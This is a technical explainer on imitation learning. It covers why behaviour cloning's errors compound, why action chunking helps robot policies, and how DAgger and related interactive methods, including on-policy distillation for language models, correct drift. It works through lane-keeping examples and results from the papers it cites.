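In every demonstration x stays at 0, so the demonstrations show only how the experts respond to y. Both experts respond with u = −0.75y, which cancels the y term. They respond quite differently to x, but no demonstration shows this.

A learner that copies −0.75y must also have some response to x, say u = −0.75y + a·x. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. To make x shrink, a has to be below −0.5 in system 1 and above −0.125 in system 2, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of x by 1.1875 per step in either system, which makes it about 31 times larger after 20 steps.

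System 1 is stable without control because a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back. The demonstrated response to y cuts this link. The expert compensates with a correction of −1.5x, which the learner never sees. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be ignoring the demonstrations.

In the full construction, half of the runs start in another region, where the right action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. Its small error there causes the first deviation in x. Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that if the best achievable error on the expert's states is ε, the clone's extra cost over H steps in at least one of the possible tasks is at least a constant times 1.05^H·ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings,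 including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

They also trained clones on a system of this kind. As an ordinary clone trained, its validation loss fell but its displacement in actual runs grew. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these errors didn't compound, and in the end random actions beat every learned policy. The system was designed to make cloning fail, so I would not treat it as a typical robot task, but the result does show that ordinary training methods can produce this failure.

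### Ways around the lower bound

The theorem applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory, and add the same amount of noise in every state. A smooth policy is approximately linear near the centre, so the learner above had to choose a single value of a.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens without these restrictions. Suppose the dynamics are either x' = 1.1x + u or x' = −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. A smooth, deterministic policy without memory has to pick one slope, and in one of the two cases a displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 within 73 steps. A policy with memory can work out the sign by comparing its last action with the result. A policy that tosses a coin at each step to choose between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x also does well. Each toss has a one in two chance of bringing the displacement to 0, where it stays. Otherwise the displacement grows by a factor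 of 2.2, so it reaches 1 from 0.001 only after nine wrong tosses in a row, which happens in one run out of 512.

The coin-tossing policy is *multimodal*, meaning it puts its probability on several separate actions. Robot developers often use diffusion policies, which can be multimodal, usually on the grounds that human demonstrators do the same task in different ways. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning even though the expert had only one way of doing the task.

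More varied data also prevents compounding errors if the expert's states spread widely and smoothly enough around its usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. Ordinary cloning then performs worse than the expert by an amount that grows only in proportion to H.

In unstable systems, only changing the training data can limit compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks with several dimensions in which the loss grows like 2^H·ε for any policy, including policies with memory. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proposes adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise moves the car off the centre line, and the recording shows how the expert steers back. The method does not require querying the expert again, and in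 a simulated running task it performed about as well as methods that collect data in several rounds.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

So far we have assumed that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Often it can't, because its network is too small or because the expert saw something that the learner doesn't see. This *misspecification* makes the error depend on the horizon again, even when actions are discrete.

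Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the clone with the best policy the learner could have chosen. They look for the smallest factor C such that

D²(clone) ≤ C · D²(best available policy) + an error that vanishes as n grows

For log loss, C is at least proportional to H. At 1,000 steps, if the best available policy has a D² of 0.0001, cloning can return a policy with a D² of around 0.1, no matter how many demonstrations it uses.

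Minimising log loss can select the worse policy. Suppose one run in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and each run has 100 steps. Policy A copies the ordinary runs perfectly but has an excess log loss of 1 per step in the unusual ones, which averages 0.1 per run. Policy B has an excess of 0.0009 per step in every run, or 0.09 per run. B has the lower log loss, even though A is wrong in only one run in a thousand. A's D² is at most 0.002, while B's is about 0.045 if its errors are small and evenly spread. In the worst case C is infinite. For example, a policy that gives probability zero to something the expert does once in a million runs has infinite log loss, even if it is otherwise perfect.

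Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better method could in principle avoid the penalty, because the demonstrations contain enough information to bring C down to a constant. However, the estimator that achieves this is impractical because it has to solve a minimax problem. They also modify the log loss so that C is never much more than H, but this requires access to the expert's probabilities. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used in interactive imitation, can do better than a factor proportional to H. They prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better, even for a simple class of language models with fixed features. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to H/K for any constant K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

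The result depends on how you measure misspecification. Foster and colleagues show that the error bound is again independent of the horizon if the best policy is close to the expert in χ² divergence, a stricter measure than Hellinger distance. This condition is demanding because the χ² divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is tiny.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested for compounding errors in simulated robots. They trained experts to control a walker, a dog and a humanoid using the exact state of the simulation. The clones received only the three most recent observations, which don't fully reveal that state. The horizon ranged from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each horizon and task. Song and colleagues scaled the return to lie between 0 and 1, and divided each clone's shortfall by its average error in predicting actions. Without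 compounding, this ratio should not depend on the horizon. It rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning, and less for the interactive method DAgger.

They contrast this with the flat Walker2d results, where the clone could represent the expert, and conclude that misspecification may be a more basic source of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations. I find this plausible, but the two results come from different papers that used different robots and inputs, so misspecification is not the only difference between them. The loss function probably doesn't explain the contrast, because Song and colleagues used squared error, and Foster and colleagues found that squared error did about as well as log loss on Walker2d. A cleaner test would use the same robot and vary only the clone's inputs.

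### Why does it help to execute several actions at once?

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*: they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before observing again. This usually raises success rates a great deal, even though the robot runs *open-loop* within a chunk, meaning that it doesn't react to what happens. The usual explanation is that chunking shortens the horizon. A run of 100 steps with chunks of ten has only ten decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

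*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* gives a more precise version. If the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the error over a run is at most a constant, independent of H, times the error on the expert's states. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

In the lane example with g = 0.9, the car drifts back by itself, but the clone steers the wrong way, with u = 0.2x. If the clone observes its displacement at every step, the displacement grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, or about 2.6 over ten steps. If it instead plans ten actions at once, wrongly assuming that the displacement will halve at each step, the planned steering shrinks along with the predicted displacement. After ten steps, the real displacement is about 0.52 of its initial value. The clone's policy is as wrong as before, but it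 no longer reacts to its own errors. With g = 1.1, chunking would not stop the displacement from growing, because it would grow even without any steering.

Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a low-level controller pulls the joints towards the commanded position. In a simple model, *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* finds that the variance of the position error is proportional to the controller's stiffness divided by its damping. With damping fixed, halving the stiffness therefore halves the variance that the same action errors cause.

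The theory also predicts that the robot has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. In a simulated tool-hanging task, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they executed somewhat longer chunks.

Two studies from August 2026 tested how much of the benefit comes from this mechanism. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a single action at every step using an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone, so it doesn't shorten the horizon. They trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations of simulated robot tasks from Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best chunk length and the best delay.

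| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunking, and on Libero-10 it came within two percentage points, so a shorter horizon can't be the main reason for the gain on these tasks. Lazzati and colleagues also prove the same upper bound on compounding errors for both methods. Their explanation is that an older observation was made when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data.

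On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the gain. A chunked policy learns to predict an action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. Lazzati and colleagues argue that combining these predictions helps, much as an average of several models often beats a single one. When they tested this by choosing the delay at random at each step, success on Tool Hang rose from 51.6% to 71.8%, close to the 75.2% with chunks.

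Pauses by human demonstrators are another part of the explanation. In one Libero task, the operator paused for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, then pulled. Suppose the pause lasts ten steps. A policy given only the current image is trained on eleven nearly identical images, ten labelled "wait" and one labelled "pull", and learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It will pull immediately in 9% of runs and still be waiting after 30 steps in about 6%. This is misspecification again, since no policy without memory can represent a fixed pause. A chunk can contain the whole pause, and a delayed policy can use an observation from before the pause began.

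In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how the demonstrator affects the number of actions a robot should execute before looking again. Their policies saw two frames and always predicted 15 actions, but the number executed varied. With human demonstrations in four simulated tasks, an intermediate number worked best. With demonstrations from a program whose actions depended only on what the policy could also see, executing a single action was best in every task. When they added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program for a furniture assembly task, an intermediate number became best again.

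Compounding errors had a smaller effect in the same furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the simple program, executing four actions at a time worked best, but the advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues also collected three rounds of 40 corrections from states where the learner had failed, but these hardly changed the best number of actions to execute. The tool-hanging experiment also used 100 demonstrations, which may explain why it favoured longer chunks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the expert's success rate of only about 70% in that experiment also contributed, because keeping just its successful runs may have made its behaviour depend on the past.

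The two studies disagree about how much the demonstrator matters. Across the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a demonstrator's actions depended on the past and how much chunking helped. They also report that policies with a long history usually perform very poorly, like the clones that copied their own last action. Zeng and colleagues got such policies to work by using a separate image encoder for older frames and randomly hiding the recent frames during training. With 200 demonstrations from the modified program, these policies still did badly when they executed fewer than four actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best of them executed fewer than four actions between observations and succeeded in 93.2% of runs, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, so the amount of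 data may account for much of the disagreement.

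## How does DAgger correct the drift, and what does it cost?

Expert recordings contain no examples of recovering from the learner's mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects such examples by running the learner and asking the expert what to do in each state the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced the method in the 2011 paper that also states the quadratic bound, and many later methods are variations on DAgger.

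### The algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty dataset and repeats five steps:

1. Run the task with the current policy. In round i, the expert chooses each action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner does.
2. Record every state the run reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states. The expert's answer becomes the label, whichever action the system carried out.
4. Add these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
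5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy that agrees best with the expert on the states it visits by itself.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. After that, β can shrink gradually or drop straight to zero. Shrinking it gradually keeps the poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit, but Ross and colleagues report that dropping to zero often works best.

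### One round in the lane

On the road with g = 1, the clone that never corrects drifts 1 metre to the right in 100 steps. DAgger has the expert label each state along the way with the steering it would choose. On this road the expert steers −0.5x at x metres right of centre, so the labels run from 0 at the centre to −0.5 at 1 metre.

The clone steers 0.01 in all of these states, so its squared loss, which was 0.0001 on the expert's recording, averages about 0.09 here. Among policies of the form u = −k·x + b, only the expert's, with k = 0.5 and b = 0, now has zero loss. If retraining still leaves an error of 0.01 in b, the car settles 2 centimetres from the centre.

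The next run shows why the algorithm keeps its old data. The car stays within 2 centimetres of the centre, so all the new labels lie between 0 and −0.01. If the algorithm trained on this run alone, a policy that always steers −0.01 would have an average loss of about 0.000001, lower than training had achieved before, yet the car would drift a metre to the left in the following run. Good and bad policies could keep alternating like this. On the combined data, the policy that always steers −0.01 has a loss of about 0.026, because the states from the first bad run are still there.

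### The argument from regret

The proof treats DAgger as a case of *online learning*. In each of n rounds, a player picks a policy πᵢ and only then finds out the loss function ℓᵢ for that round, which an opponent may have chosen. The player's *regret* is the average loss over the rounds minus the average loss of the single policy that would have been best in hindsight:

regret = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π)

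A method is *no-regret* if its regret shrinks to zero (or below) as n grows. One such method picks, in each round, the policy with the lowest total loss over all previous rounds. It is no-regret if the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount as the policy's parameters change. The squared loss of a linear policy is strongly convex if training also penalises large weights. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex, so the proof doesn't directly cover networks.

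In DAgger, ℓᵢ(π) measures how much π disagrees with the expert on the states that πᵢ visited. Retraining on all the data is the same as picking the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Write ε* for the average loss of the best single policy on the whole dataset. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) = ε* + regret

Every term on the left is a policy's loss on the states it visits itself. The terms average ε* + regret, so at least one of the n policies has a loss of at most ε* + regret on its own states, a guarantee that behaviour cloning does not offer.

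Ross and colleagues show that the regret becomes negligible after a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, if each round includes enough runs to measure the loss accurately. With only a few runs per round, their proof requires on the order of H² rounds. Letting the expert choose some of the actions adds another error term, which disappears as β falls to zero.

### Recoverability

Even if the learner rarely disagrees with the expert on the states it visits, its total cost can be high if a single wrong action adds a lot to it. The *recoverability* parameter μ is the most that one wrong action can add, in any state, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

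Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. At t = 0 the expert does everything, and at t = H the learner does. Raising t by one replaces a single expert action with the learner's, in a state that the learner reached, and the expert still finishes the run. The change costs nothing if the two agree and at most μ if they don't. If ε is the learner's average probability of disagreeing with the expert on its own states, adding up the H changes gives

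cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + μ·H·ε

In the lane, suppose the cost of a step is the car's distance from the centre in metres. An action that puts the car a metre out of place adds at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 to the total, because the expert then halves the displacement at every step. If no action can be wrong by more than a metre, μ is therefore 2 for a run of any length, and DAgger's bound is linear in H. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that bound is 0.2, while cloning's bound of H²ε is 10. At the fork, a wrong turn loses H points even if the expert takes over afterwards, so μ = H and DAgger's bound is H²ε, the same as cloning's.

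Foster and colleagues express the guarantee in terms of data. If the learner can represent the expert and has N policies to choose from, its loss after n runs is at most a constant times μ·H·log N / n. This is linear in H when μ is a constant and quadratic when μ is of order H. (Cloning with log loss achieves the linear rate with no queries at all if one policy serves every step, so this bound alone doesn't justify asking the expert.)

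The guarantee also depends on ε*, which is measured over every state in the dataset, including states that only poor early policies visited. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, construct a task in which including such states makes DAgger settle permanently on the wrong policy. Each run has three choices between left and right, and the learner can only pick the same direction for all three. The expert first chooses left, but the system slips to the right-hand side up to one time in four (exactly one in four in this example). The expert then goes right twice after a slip, and left twice otherwise.

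"Always left" is the better policy, averaging 0.5 disagreements per run against 1 for "always right". But suppose the only initial demonstration includes a slip, so that its labels are left, right, right. The majority is "right", so the learner starts by always going right. On that path it gets the labels left, right, right again, and the same happens in every later round. Its regret is zero, because "always right" is the best policy for the states in the dataset. A clone given enough demonstrations would find "always left". More initial demonstrations make the bad start very unlikely, and a learner that could give different answers in different states would not have the problem.

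### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, using simple linear models for all three. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered around a track floating in space, which the kart could fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps because most of the expert's laps looked alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. With SMILe, an older method that picks randomly at each step among the policies trained so far, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

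In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. With DAgger, Mario travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. He went slightly farther when β was halved each round than when it dropped to zero after the first round (3,030 against 2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest that the occasional expert action freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the early data more varied.

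The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, using the guess for each letter to help predict the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as input, which amounts to cloning, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

When SEARN, a comparison method in these experiments, was set to replace each policy completely with the next, it was unstable in Mario but did about as well as DAgger on handwriting. Ross and colleagues say this is because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, whereas a wrong jump changes everything on the screen. Keeping old data therefore probably matters most where the policy strongly influences the states it visits.

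### Mistakes of unequal cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong on a road beside a cliff. Suppose one policy can't match the expert's steering exactly and disagrees on 5 of 100 steps. Another policy drives over the edge at once, and the expert's advice from then on is to go straight. The second policy disagrees only on the first step, so it is better by DAgger's measure.

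An alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the expert's label with a cost. The learner runs the task up to a random step, tries some action there, and hands over to the expert, who finishes the run. The algorithm records the total cost from that step on, adds it to the earlier data, and trains a policy to pick actions with low recorded costs. Driving off the cliff gets a very high cost, while a small steering error that the expert can correct gets a low one. The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's, but without μ, because the error term already measures cost.

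Collecting this information takes a lot of expert effort. In the basic version, the expert must complete a whole run to provide one number about one action, while DAgger would get a label for every state in the run. The costs can also be misleading if the expert is much more skilled than the learner. In another example from the same paper, the expert takes a short cut along a narrow road with a drop on both sides. The short cut has a lower recorded cost because the expert drives it safely, but no policy available to the learner can stay on it. AggreVaTe would train the learner to take the short cut even if the learner could have managed the longer, safer road.

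### Labelling actions without performing them

In DAgger's third step, a human expert has to say what they would do while the learned policy is in control. This caused a problem for Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they trained a drone to fly between trees using one camera. The pilot labelled the drone's flight by moving a joystick that didn't control it, and without feedback tended to turn too hard. In the lane at g = 1, a car trained on labels four times too large would steer −2x and move back and forth between x and −x forever.

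The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would take the drone, and replayed the video at a third of its speed for labelling. Because the learner could also crash the drone, they let the pilot take over or force a landing. These interventions remove some of the states DAgger would have labelled. The guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

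After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park and about 40 metres in dense forest. The pilot managed about 80 metres in the forest. Performance there got slightly worse after the second round, then improved. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with drift. In the park, 29% of failures involved trees outside the camera's narrow field of view, and 32% involved branches and leaves that were hard to see.

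Laskey and colleagues measured the labelling problem by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations, and separately labelled 40 of the robot's own runs by watching them at half speed and indicating corrections with a mouse. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and policies trained with DAgger about 40%.

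Five of the students later labelled runs that they had steered themselves. The correlation between their original actions and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The mouse may explain some of the mismatch, since the two methods used different controls. Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, explains that a person giving a demonstration keeps adjusting to what the robot does, and so soon corrects a first push that is too weak or too strong. A person labelling a video can't make these corrections because they never see the effect of the label.

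### Adding noise to demonstrations

One way to avoid such labels is to leave the expert in control and add noise to the demonstrations, so that they include recoveries. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) train a first clone, measure how far its actions differ from the expert's, and set the size of the noise in the next demonstrations to match.

Four people used DART to train a robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects on a shelf. With 40 demonstrations, ordinary cloning succeeded in 49% of trials. Adding noise with three times the measured variance raised this to 79%. Six times the variance gave 72%, perhaps because that much noise made the robot hard to operate.

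The noise may need scaling up because noise that matches the size of the clone's single errors doesn't reproduce the states those errors lead to when they add up. In the lane example, each of the clone's steering errors is 0.01 metres, and the clone ends up a metre from the centre because it never corrects them. Noise of the same size would leave the expert's car only about a centimetre from the centre, because the expert keeps correcting it.

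DART also avoids most of the risk of running policies early in their training. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert. The two methods reached similar final performance on four simulated walking and running tasks. On the humanoid, DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the policy less often.

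### Letting the human take over

In *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the learner drive until the human decides it is in danger. The human then takes control, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the human's driving goes into the dataset, so every label is an action the human performed and saw the result of.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All three methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels. Over roughly a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They say these numbers are too small to be statistically convincing. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger also learned faster, and DAgger became unstable in later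 rounds. They suspect this instability arose because the human's labels got worse as the learner took control more of the time.

Human takeover has become a common way to collect corrections on real robots. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), for instance, the operator of a clothes-folding robot takes control when a fold goes wrong and releases it once the cloth is back in a workable position. The states leading up to a takeover get no labels, though, because the human isn't in control yet. The method also fails if errors develop faster than a person can react.

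### Who watches the robot?

HG-DAgger requires one person to watch each robot all the time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) proposes alerting the operator automatically when the contact force on the robot differs from the predicted force, so that one person can supervise several robots. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead bases its alerts on a model that estimates progress on the task. In tests with a current robot model and real human interventions, it rarely alerted the operator during runs that were going well, whereas two earlier automatic methods often wasted the operator's time this way, especially in the first rounds.

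A program can sometimes replace the human expert, as in the Mario experiment, and a strong language model can similarly label a weaker one's text. *OPTED* (2026) uses an automatic teacher to train a driving policy in simulation on the states the policy itself reaches. The paper argues for labels over a reward because reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction, and the simulator must render camera images at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

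Labels that are easy to collect can still be bad. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with an automatic planner, PDM-Lite, as the expert. The planner took over whenever the learner had a collision. The paper then checked what the planner would have done in the moments before each takeover. In the last 20 frames before takeover, 43.2% of its plans led to a predicted collision, and in the last 40 frames 29.6% did, compared with 0.47% after takeover.

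These are predictions from a simple motion model, and many of the states were probably close to hopeless by then. *RoG-DAgger* also cites the planner's limited range of manoeuvres and the differences between how the planner and the learner drive as causes. DAgger guarantees the learner's performance only relative to the expert's, so it offers little protection in states where the expert would crash too.

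## When does asking the expert beat collecting more demonstrations?

Foster and colleagues proved that when the learner can represent the expert and the recordings are clean, interactive methods have no better worst-case guarantee than cloning. But they often do better in practice. Language-model developers widely use one such method, *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token.

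Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the theory on language models. They created an expert by training a model with reinforcement learning, then taught the original model to imitate it. The two models are the same network with different weights, so the student can represent the expert. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the clone fell well short of its expert.

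The theorem's prediction therefore seems to hold when its conditions do, so the advantage of asking the expert must come from tasks that break those conditions. Two explanations from 2026 are that the expert makes mistakes and that the learner is too small to copy the expert.

### Experts that sometimes slip

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, start from reports that on-policy distillation beats cloning even when teacher and student share an architecture. They suggest that the teacher is a noisy version of the expert we actually want:

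π_η(a | s) = (1 − η)·πᴱ(a | s) + η·ν(a | s)

At each step, the noisy expert slips with probability η and draws its action from the noise distribution ν instead. The learner sees only the noisy expert but has to do as well as the clean one. Cloning's guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that, with enough recordings, the clone performs as well as the noisy expert.

A recording of H steps contains no slip with probability (1 − η)^H. For η = 0.05, about six in a thousand recordings are free of slips at 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 at 200 steps.

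Suppose a maze has 100 junctions in a row, each with one correct turn and one that leads to a dead end. A recording shows the last junction only if the expert got the first 99 right, which happens about once in 160 recordings, so seeing that junction five times takes about 800 recordings. A learner that already knows the first 99 turns can walk to the last junction and ask the expert there, because the expert's mistakes no longer end the run. If it asks on five separate runs, the majority answer is correct 99.9% of the time. Learning the whole maze this way, one junction at a time, takes 500 runs. With 200 junctions, the learner needs 1,000 runs, while seeing the last junction five times takes about 135,000 recordings.

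Sriraman and colleagues prove that the gap is general. Suppose the clean expert always takes the same action in a given state, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses among N policies. To come within Δ of the clean expert's return, a learner with recordings alone may need a number proportional to

(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log N / Δ

For η = 0.05, the first factor is about 187 at 100 steps and about 31,600 at 200. This holds even if the learner knows η and ν exactly. The factor becomes a serious problem once slips happen more than about once per run. At η = 0.01 and H = 100, it is only 2.8.

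With queries, the number of runs is proportional to

log N / ( Δ · (1 − η(1 + ρ))² )

where ρ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any single action. H doesn't appear, and for η = 0.05 and a small ρ the noise multiplies the cost by only about 1.1. The learner doesn't need to know the noise, but η(1 + ρ) has to be below 1. The reason is that the right action has a probability of at least 1 − η, while noise gives a wrong one at most ηρ. The condition makes the right action the most common answer, so that asking repeatedly reveals it. For experts that randomise, Sriraman and colleagues have an algorithm that needs to know the noise and whose number of runs grows with H², which is still far better than exponential growth.

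### Tests with a noisy teacher

Sriraman and colleagues based a training method, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), on this analysis. Like DAgger, NAIL queries the expert in states that the student reaches. The student always takes its most probable token (*greedy* decoding), whereas standard on-policy distillation samples tokens from the student's probabilities.

In their first experiment, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running total after each one. The teacher could do this perfectly, but the researchers replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time. A random digit is right one time in seven, so until the first mistake, each total was wrong with probability 0.17. After that mistake, they made all the remaining digits random. Fewer than 9,000 of the 3 million recordings were free of mistakes.

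With this noisy teacher, cloning learned nothing, while two versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing, although it queries the teacher just as NAIL does. A student that matches the noisy teacher's probabilities and samples from them gets 17% of the totals wrong, so its answers go wrong as early as the recorded demonstrations do. With greedy decoding, the student writes the right digit as long as it ranks that digit as most probable, so its next query to the teacher starts from a correct partial answer. A little randomness in decoding did no harm, but NAIL got worse as the randomness increased.

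With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as the theory predicts. Its results were more mixed with shorter sums and lower noise levels, where it sometimes did better with slightly noisy recordings than with clean ones. Sriraman and colleagues compare this to DART, which adds noise to the demonstrations so that the learner sees how to recover.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was one with 270 million. To make the teacher noisy, the experimenters raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. This cut the teacher's accuracy from 59.9% to 0%, and many of its answers became strings of random characters. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation then brought the student down to 0% as well. Students trained with NAIL improved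 on their starting accuracy of 9.1%.

Remarkably, a student can learn from a teacher that never gets a problem right, but the noise is artificial. Changing the temperature doesn't change the teacher's most probable token, so a developer could lower the temperature and record clean demonstrations. Nobody can do that with a human demonstrator. However, people often make the same mistake every time, and asking again doesn't correct it. The addition task is also a worst case, because one wrong total made everything after it useless. The experiments confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how much of on-policy distillation's advantage in ordinary use comes from noise.

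### Learners too small to copy the expert

With the clean teacher on GSM8K, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. A likely reason is that a student with 270 million parameters can't represent a teacher with a billion. Noise can't explain the gap, because the teacher was clean.

Such misspecification can make a clone's errors depend on the horizon, but Zhang, Gai and colleagues show that it also hurts when there is only one decision. Suppose a teacher usually solves a problem with a short argument that the student can't reproduce, and once in 1,000 answers writes out a longer solution that the student could learn. The student then needs about 1,000 recordings to see one useful example. They measure this with the ratio

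C = largest value of π*(y | x) / πᴱ(y | x)

where x is a problem, y is a complete answer, and π* is the best policy that the student can represent. In the example C is 1,000. They prove that any method that learns only from n recordings can fall short of the best available policy by an amount proportional to C·log N / n, up to the maximum possible loss. If the student can represent a perfect expert, C is 1 and the problem disappears.

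With queries, the student can write the longer solution itself and get the teacher's probability for it. This helps only if the teacher's probabilities steer the student towards answers that earn a reward. In an example from Zhang, Gai and colleagues, answers are points (x, y) scattered around a centre that the policy chooses. A point earns a reward of 1 if y is positive, and the expert's centre is (−2, 2). A student that can only use centres with x = 0 comes closest to the expert at (0, 2), where it earns the reward 97.7% of the time. A student that can only use centres with x = y comes closest at (0, 0), where it earns the reward half the time. It could have done as well as the expert at (2, 2), but imitation lowers y to bring x closer to the expert's, even though x doesn't affect the reward.

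The same issue may explain why teachers of equal size can have very different effects. Zhang, Gai and colleagues trained the same student with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student initially scored 25.0% on two years of the AIME competition. One teacher raised its score to 32.8%, the other only to 27.1%.

### Learning what is good instead of what the expert does

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that it is enough for a learner that can query the expert to represent the expert's *value function*, Q(s, a). This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on. The learner may not need to represent the expert's policy.

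A value function can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose there are 20 states with two equally good actions in each, and the expert has an arbitrary favourite in every state. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible experts, and they can all share one value function. A learner that only has to match the expert's return can ignore these favourites.

Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation), uses a standard identity for the gap between expert and learner:

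J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₜ E[ Q(sₜ, expert's action) − Q(sₜ, learner's action) ],  sₜ ~ learner's states at step t

The learner never observes a reward, so Q is unknown, but it has a list of candidate value functions that includes the true one. OVI trains a policy for one step of the task at a time. It runs the policies already trained for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state they reach. It then alternates between two updates. First, it picks the candidate under which the expert's actions most outscore the learner's. Second, it raises the learner's probability of the actions that score highly under that candidate. Once the expert's actions don't outscore the learner's under any candidate, they don't under the true value function either, so the learner loses nothing at that step.

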